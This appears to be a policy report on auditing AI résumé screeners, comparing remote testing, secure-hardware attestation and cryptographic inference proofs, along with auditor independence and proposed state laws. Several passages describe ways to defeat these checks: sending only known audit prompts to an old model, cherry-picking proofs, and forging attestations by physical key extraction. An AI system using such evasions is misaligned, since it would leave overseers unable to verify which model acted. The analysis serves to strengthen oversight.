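With any remote test, the auditor has to trust that the server ran the right model. Even if it did, the result may be out of date a month later, because developers update and retire models. A vendor may also switch to a cheaper model, or a cloud host may save money by running a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits.

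*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers generated from the weights Meta had released. Eleven of the services gave detectably different answers.

An auditor could adapt this method to a hiring tool without any special access. During the audit, the auditor would save about ten answers to each prompt in a set, then resubmit the prompts monthly and test whether the pattern of answers had changed. This would catch many switches to a different model. It could miss a small change that affected only certain résumés, and a vendor that learned the prompts could evade the test by sending only those to the old model.

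Checking version numbers in the vendor's logs takes even less work, and is enough if the vendor and developer record them honestly. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs are for cases where the auditor cannot rely on them to do so.

### Secure hardware

Some processors and graphics chips can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the program starts, the chip calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The program then calculates a hash of the model weights it loads.

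The auditor then sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The chip signs the number and the hashes with its key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash of the weights with that of the version under audit. This process is called attestation. If both checks pass, the auditor sends encrypted résumés, which the program decrypts only inside the protected area. The auditor can therefore test the model without seeing its weights or showing the résumés to the developer.

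This protection slows a model only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on protected processors, and the number of tokens handled per second fell by less than 10%. On protected Nvidia H100 graphics chips, it fell by 4% to 8%. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used a protected area to run standard audit benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model.

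The weakness of secure hardware is physical security. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which in an audit belongs to the developer or its cloud host, the companies the auditor wants to check.

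### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without depending on a trustworthy machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. Kroll and colleagues proposed the same kind of commitment for a company's code and rules. For each reply, the developer then generates a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights.

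Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Most of what a language model does is multiply large tables of numbers, and a much simpler relative of these proofs shows why such work is easy to check. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

*A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and *C* has rows (4, 4) and (10, 9).

The checker picks random numbers, say *r* = (1, 3). Multiplying *B* by *r* gives (2, 7), and multiplying *A* by that gives (16, 34). But *C* times *r* is (16, 37), so the claim is false; the last number in *C* should be 8. With tables of thousands of rows, the checker does a tiny fraction of the original work, and a few random choices will almost certainly expose a wrong answer. FlashProve's cryptography gives the checker similar confidence without having the tables.

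Older systems could handle only much smaller models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took almost 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second. Each proof was 18.78 MB and took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The commitment took 39 minutes to create and could then cover about 16 million requests.

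It took 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time to prove a reply as to generate it, but the proofs would still be cheap for an audit. A paired test with 1,170 pairs requires 2,340 replies. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system proves 24 requests in about 225 seconds, so it would finish the test in about six hours. If a suitable machine costs $3 an hour to rent, the proofs would cost about $18. They would fill 44 GB and take about 11 hours to check one after another. At the same rental price, a proof for each real applicant would cost less than a cent.

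A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request, and a résumé, a job description and the vendor's instructions will often exceed that together. The published results are also for an openly available model, and a developer's best closed models may be larger. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match, so somebody still has to check.

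| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Measured cost | Largest model in the work described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The developer's server | No comparable figure | 405 billion parameters |
| Secure hardware | The chipmaker, and whoever has the machine | 4% to 8% lower speed on H100s | 70 billion |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the chip time | 400 billion |

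Only the remote interface lets an auditor look at activations. The other two methods establish which model ran, and an auditor could combine them with the interface. For example, a protected area could run the race edit and attest that nothing else changed. FlashProve currently proves ordinary replies, so developers would have to extend it to cover an edited model.

### What a proof cannot show

A valid proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but the input could still be unrealistic. One set of New York audits relied on randomly generated scores. A vendor could run a real model on equally meaningless résumés and attach a valid proof to every result.

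A vendor could also run the test with twenty different prompts and submit the proofs only for the prompt that gave the smallest gap. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the résumés and have the vendor commit to its prompt before the test begins.

The proof does not cover the rest of the hiring tool either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, made a similar point about AI agents, saying that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. In hiring, that software includes knock-out questions, cut-offs and any processing of a score before a recruiter sees it. A dishonest vendor could obtain a proven score from the approved model, file the proof and show the recruiter a score from another model. Someone would have to compare the proofs with the vendor's logs and the employer's decisions, which requires access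 to those records.

### Theft, staffing and independence

Developers have good reason to worry about theft, but the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk by having evaluators use the company's own devices on its premises. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper co-wrote, argues that working inside the developer allows deeper access under stronger security controls. Evaluators can also improve security. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

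The risk of a leak would grow if many firms needed access. Eleven firms produced the published New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues found. If each had its own copy of a model and a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10%. Remote access or a single shared examination would avoid most of that risk.

Skilled staff are scarce too. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If examining a model for hiring bias took as much work, a team of six could examine about ten models a year. That might cover the general-purpose models that most vendors rent, but it would fall far short of covering every hiring tool. Some of the team would also need to know about employment discrimination, which is not METR's field.

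METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, among other conditions. By those standards, METR and Transluce are more independent of the developers than an audit firm is of a vendor that pays its fee.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire is also in an awkward position because, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more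 than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have declined.

Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have government backing, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Conflict-of-interest rules would not change that. The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a dispute, but a developer can decline any of these too. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

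## Possible requirements for tools built on general-purpose models

Model developers have so far given outsiders access to their models by agreement, to study risks other than hiring bias. A legislature could require more, but which requirements would be useful depends on how a hiring tool works and who holds each part of it.

In a hypothetical but realistic case, an employer with 1,500 staff buys a résumé screener to fill 20 kinds of job, including bookkeeper, and receives 10,000 applications a year. The vendor has 400 customers of similar size. It runs a small open-weight model on its own servers to compare each résumé with the job description and discard the poorest matches. It sends each remaining résumé in a prompt over the internet to another company's closed model, which scores it from 0 to 100. The employer interviews applicants who score at least 70. The closed model's developer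 updates it four times a year.

The table compares five possible legal requirements. The comparison is original analysis, not a summary of any bill. The cost estimates are rough and based on assumed prices of one to ten cents per model call and $5,000 per week of an auditor's time.

| Requirement | Who supplies what | Suppressed factor it could find | Likely cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
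| Results by position, plus paired tests in the real setup | Employer: outcomes and applicants' race and sex. Vendor: a test account with the employer's settings | Any attribute the auditor thinks to vary, or a gap in one job that pooling would hide | $4,400 to $44,000 a year in model calls, plus a few weeks' work | Too few applicants per job, an attribute nobody tested, an update after the test |
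| Prompts, thresholds, logs and version history | Vendor and employer, with version names from the developer | A biased instruction, filter or cut-off, or a gap that began with an update | $10,000 to $20,000 a year | Missing or false records, or a bias the model learned in training |
| Internal access to models the vendor trains or hosts | Vendor: weights and code | A bias in the matching model, including one that test résumés do not trigger | About $100,000 per audit | The bias is in the closed model |
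| Activation tests run by the developer under an evaluator's supervision | Developer: the model, computing power and staff. Vendor: its prompt | A gap that depends on how the model represents race or sex, or possibly a factor that output tests missed | About $135,000 per examination, which vendors could share | The developer refuses, or tests the wrong prompt or version |
| Weights open to every hiring auditor | Developer: a copy for each audit firm | The same, with more freedom to explore | About $1.5 million for 11 firms, plus hardware and security | A leak, or auditors without the skills to use the weights |

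### Results by position and paired tests

The estimate for model calls assumes one full round of paired tests a year, covering ten attributes in all 20 jobs with an adaptive search of about 160,000 pairs. After each of the other three updates, the auditor would run a shorter check that pools the jobs. If changing a name changes 6% of decisions, detecting a 2-point difference in this check would take about 2,000 pairs per attribute, after correcting for ten comparisons. At two calls per pair, the year's total is 440,000 calls. The short checks would miss a preference for men in one job if a preference for women in another cancelled it out.

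One employer's results for a single job are often too sparse to rule out chance. They are still worth collecting because real applicants differ in ways an auditor writing test résumés may not think of.

The audit should also state the job, the dates and the model version. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of New York's published audits, and some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones. In this case, a report with data that old would describe a model that the developer had since replaced several times. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores and disclosing the thresholds that employers set. Here that would mean reporting who scored at least 70, which New York's median formula does not show.

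Some current bills would require audits at times that don't suit this tool. New Jersey's A4981 would require employers to get an independent assessment before they use automated decision systems (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*). A committee discussed it in November 2026 but did not vote. An employer has no results of its own before first use, so the assessor would have to rely on paired tests or other customers' data. Another New Jersey bill would forbid employers to keep using a tool that had not had a bias audit within a year (LegiPlex, 2026, *New Jersey Assembly Bill A1021*). Balvir Singh introduced it in January 2026, and Legilist's *A 1021* (2026) records no action since. A yearly audit of this screener would be out of date within about three months unless somebody repeated the paired tests after each update.

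### What the records add

Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply for bookkeeping jobs over a year. The tool advances 168 men and 132 women, an impact ratio of 0.79. The z-score is about 2.9, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor changes the names on more than a thousand résumés and finds no difference in the results.

In the vendor's records, the auditor finds a prompt instructing the model to favour "continuous recent experience", and logs showing that 120 of the women had taken a career break, compared with 30 of the men. The tool advanced 60% of applicants without a break and 20% of those with one, and these rates were the same for men and women. The auditor therefore runs paired tests on career breaks and confirms that a break lowers scores.

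The vendor deletes the instruction, and the rate for applicants with a break rises to 50%. If the same people applied again, the tool would advance 177 men and 168 women, a ratio of 0.95. The remaining penalty comes from the model's own response to the break. To test whether that response depends on sex, the auditor can add the same break to a résumé and submit it under a man's name and a woman's. If the break lowers women's chances more, the tool is treating identical applications differently. If it lowers both equally, the legal question is whether the employer can justify the penalty as job-related. The auditor can establish all of this without access to the model's activations.

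The investigation depends on the vendor having kept its prompts and logs, and on knowing when the model changed. Colorado's replacement act requires vendors to tell employers about material updates, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Bias Audit Law with New Transparency Framework* (2026), but a vendor can't report a model change it doesn't know about. If the developer offers dated versions of its model, the vendor can keep using one version and rerun a few thousand saved applications on the next before switching. The law could require that comparison, which in this case would cost less than the shorter paired check.

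A bill from the Connecticut legislature's Labor and Public Employees Committee, sSB 435, would combine much of this. According to *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), an analysis by OLR, the legislature's research office, the bill would require a yearly audit by a state-approved auditor, who would examine error rates, disparate impact, data sources and the effects of thresholds, and test for less discriminatory alternatives. The vendor would have to give the employer all the information needed to comply. However, the AI law Connecticut adopted, SB 5, requires notices instead of audits, according to Cunningham and Witt.

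New York State Assembly bill A3779 would require a yearly assessment that identifies "the attributes and modeling techniques that the tool uses". This is feasible for a small model with a fixed list of inputs, but nobody could list every attribute used by a closed language model that reads whole résumés, even with access to the weights. The bill would make employers or vendors keep design and development records for three years, but it does not mention the company that trained an underlying model. An assessor would probably end up describing the prompt and the fields that the vendor sends to the model.

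### Models on the vendor's own servers

The matching model deserves separate attention because applications it discards never reach the closed model. An auditor who tested only the closed model would miss those rejections.

Internal access is much easier to arrange here because the vendor has the weights and doesn't need another company's permission. The cost estimate is based on what pymetrics paid for its audit. An audit of this screener could cost less if the vendor uses a public model without changing it, because every vendor that hosts the model could use one auditor's findings about its internals. The audit could cost more if the vendor has trained the model further on customers' hiring decisions, because the auditor would have to examine that data too.

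A rule that covered only models hosted by vendors could give vendors a reason to choose the models that auditors are least able to examine. A vendor that replaced a closed model with an open-weight one on its own servers would face a $100,000 audit of the model's internals, which a competitor renting a closed model would avoid. Asking for internal access only after cheaper tests have failed would weaken that incentive, particularly if the same rule applied to rented models.

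### Activation tests and open weights

The $135,000 estimate assumes that a hiring examination would take about 27 person-weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic's research did. Repeating the examination after each of the year's four updates would cost $540,000. Evaluators would need to automate most of the work after the first examination, or accept that their findings covered only one version of the model.

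Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that could reduce the time auditors spend at the developer. Auditors would get complete access to a mock version of the model, write and debug their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real model. For hiring tests, an open-weight model might serve as the mock version. Auditors would still have to check that their tests worked on the closed model, because a direction that represents race in one model has no meaning in another.

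For the bookkeeper's screener, the evaluator could ask the developer to edit the model's representation of sex and see whether the remaining career-break penalty shrinks. If it does, the model probably treats a break partly as a sign that the applicant is a woman or a mother. The vendor might also be able to use the edit as a fix if no change to the prompt works. This is a more realistic use of internal access than a general search for hidden factors, which would take longer and produce more false leads.

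The law would need to distinguish between representing a trait and acting on it. *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill by New York State Assembly member Solages, would bar employers from using automated systems to "infer a worker's protected status". It defines workers as employees and contractors, so the ban probably does not cover applicants. If a legislature extended it to applicants, employers might violate it by using almost any language model, because activation tests could show that the model had inferred a woman's sex from her name even if her score did not depend on it.

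The case for giving every hiring auditor the model's weights is weak. If 11 firms each spent 27 person-weeks on the same model, they would repeat most of one another's work, at a cost of about $1.5 million. The main benefit would be that auditors could run tests without waiting for the developer to approve each one, but a small team on the developer's premises could have the same freedom. One leaked copy of the weights would also do permanent damage. Even with the weights, auditors would still need the vendor's prompt.

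### When to look deeper

The Connecticut and New York bills could bar an employer from using a tool after a bad audit result. Connecticut's sSB 435 would prohibit using a tool if its latest audit had found any disparate impact, unless the state's labor commissioner approved the employer's corrections. New York's A3779 would require the employer to stop using the tool until it had taken reasonable steps to remedy the disparity. The employer could also defend the tool to the state's labor commissioner as the least discriminatory method available.

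These rules could stop fair tools if the test for disparate impact relies on the impact ratio alone. Suppose a tool would advance half of all applicants, whatever their race. In a job with 40 Black and 200 White applicants, chance alone would put the impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 about 12% of the time. With 20 jobs of that size, about two would fail the test in a typical year. OLR notes that Connecticut's bill left the definition of disparate impact to later regulations, which could also require statistical significance.

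The sequence suggested here is not part of any bill. Paired tests and records access would be routine. If the tests showed a gap too large to be explained by chance, the vendor would have a fixed period to explain it from the records and confirm the explanation with further paired tests, as in the career-break example. The developer would have to run supervised activation tests only if the gap remained unexplained, or if the vendor knew the cause but could not remove it. The EU's strictest assessment procedure similarly lets an outside assessor access a model's parameters only after exhausting other reasonable means.

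One applicant's complaint should lead to tests, but it is a weak reason to examine a model's internals. An auditor can rerun the application dozens of times under different names in an afternoon. If changing the name never changes the result, the auditor can vary other details or check the vendor's logs for a filter. Several complaints about the same kind of rejection would justify a wider search.

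Regulators would also need a way to get the evidence. California's AB 1018 would have entitled the attorney general to an unredacted copy of a company's performance evaluation or disparate-impact assessment within 30 days of a request, according to LegiPlex. An official could then use the copy to decide whether a vendor's explanation was good enough before asking the model developer for anything.

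A rule that requires internal examination only after a gap or a complaint would never lead to the examination of a factor that stayed inactive during testing, which is where internal access could in theory help most. A regulator could reduce that risk by having evaluators examine one widely used model each year without a specific suspicion. The experiments with planted traits suggest that such a search would often fail, so it would be better as a research programme than as a condition for selling hiring tools.

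### One examination for many employers

A vendor like this one could not afford a $135,000 examination alone, but 40 vendors renting the same model could split the cost and pay about $3,400 each. They could also share the test résumés, the list of attributes that caused trouble and any activation edit that worked.

The findings would not necessarily apply to every vendor's tool, because the effect of a name depends on what the vendor does with it. Suppose a foreign-sounding name lowers the model's score by 2 points, and scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90. Two points are 5% of that range, so if a vendor sets its cut-off for interviews at 70, one in 20 applicants with such names would lose an interview because of it. If another vendor uses the same model but removes names before sending it résumés, its applicants would avoid that particular harm.

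A vendor's prompt can also create a gap that the evaluators never saw, as details about the employer did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. If evaluators test ten vendors' prompts chosen at random and find no gap, up to 26% of vendors' prompts could still produce one, at 95% confidence (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). They would need to test 59 prompts and find no gap to lower that limit to 5%.

A shared examination is therefore more useful when it finds a problem. If a model penalises career breaks under several unrelated prompts, every vendor that rents it has good reason to test for that penalty. Each vendor still has to run paired tests in its own product if the examination finds nothing.

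Hiring audits could build partly on recent state laws. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of major developers of the most advanced models. The Illinois law is about safety, but legislators could add hiring tests to the audits it already requires. The same article describes two California laws from September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

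Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out covered audits. A covered audit is an assessment "needed for compliance with state law". California's hiring regulations encourage bias testing but don't require it, so a voluntary hiring audit may fall outside that definition. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 also bars people from carrying out covered audits if they have financial or other interests that could impair their independence. A similar rule for hiring audits would address some of the objections to the pymetrics audit.

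### If the developer refuses

The vendor in this case has little power to insist on access to the model's internals. Its customers receive 4 million applications a year, so at one cent a call it pays the developer at most $40,000 a year. Even at ten cents a call, it would pay $400,000, which is unlikely to persuade a large developer to give access to the internals of its most valuable product.

Contracts can still secure some help for auditors. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to write audit support and notice of changes into their contracts with vendors, and to avoid "black box" tools in regulated jurisdictions. The vendor could seek similar terms from the model's developer before building its product. A stable version of the model and permission to run many tests would be easier to get than access to activations, and would help the auditor more often.

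Sharing liability would increase the pressure on vendors but might not reach the model's developer. Connecticut's sSB 435 would have made employers and vendors jointly liable for violations. It covered companies that develop or substantially modify a hiring tool, and a firm that only sells access to a general-purpose model could have argued that it does neither. The bill would also have let companies withhold trade secrets, but they would have had to disclose this and explain why, and an auditor could at least have reported that explanation.

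Some refusals by developers will be reasonable. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few weights may be harmless, while some other data could let an auditor reconstruct a model. They suggest letting developers challenge specific requests and having someone settle the dispute. An independent technical expert could decide, for instance, that the evaluator may have average scores after an edit but not the raw activations.

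If the developer still refuses, the law can restrict use of the tool instead. An employer that cannot explain or remove a serious gap would have to stop using the screener for that job. The vendor could then try removing the details that cause the gap, or switch to another model. The developer's refusal alone is poor evidence of a problem if the paired tests and results show none.

Suspending a screening tool also has a drawback, because people would make the decisions again, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment found that human employers discriminate too. A regulator that suspended a tool over a small gap might send applicants back to a worse process. It could avoid this by allowing time for a repair and reserving suspension for large gaps or vendors that would not cooperate.

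### The case for leaving internal access out

Discrimination law concerns what happens to applicants, and an auditor can observe that from a tool's decisions. If changing a name changes the decision, the tool has treated the applicant differently, whatever its activations look like. If no test or hiring record shows an effect, it is hard to say what harm an unusual pattern in the activations has done. On this view, regulators should spend their money on more tests with more varied résumés.

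The planted-trait experiments give this argument some support. Output-only methods often found more than internal ones, even when researchers had trained the models to conceal something. In the bookkeeper example, one sentence in the prompt caused most of the gap, and the vendor could fix it without knowing anything about the model's internals.

Frequent updates strengthen the argument. An auditor can repeat the short paired check after each update for $400 to $4,000. An internal examination costs more than 30 times the top of that range, and some of what evaluators learn about one version may not apply to the next.

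There is also a shortage of qualified auditors. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* reports doubts about whether employers can yet find credible outside auditors for their tools. Some of New York's auditors used random scores, which supports those doubts. A firm that cannot run a realistic output test is unlikely to interpret activations correctly.

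If legislators ask for internal access, they might fail to pass even the simpler requirements. States are moving away from audit mandates and towards disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026). MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that no other jurisdiction has copied New York City's law. A bill that also required access to developers' weights would attract wealthy opponents who have no strong reason to fight paired tests.

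This argument is persuasive for a routine yearly audit. It is weaker when a vendor can measure a gap but cannot remove it, because the instructions that Karvonen and Marks tried did not reliably work, while the activation edit usually did. The argument also assumes that auditors will keep finding new attributes to test.
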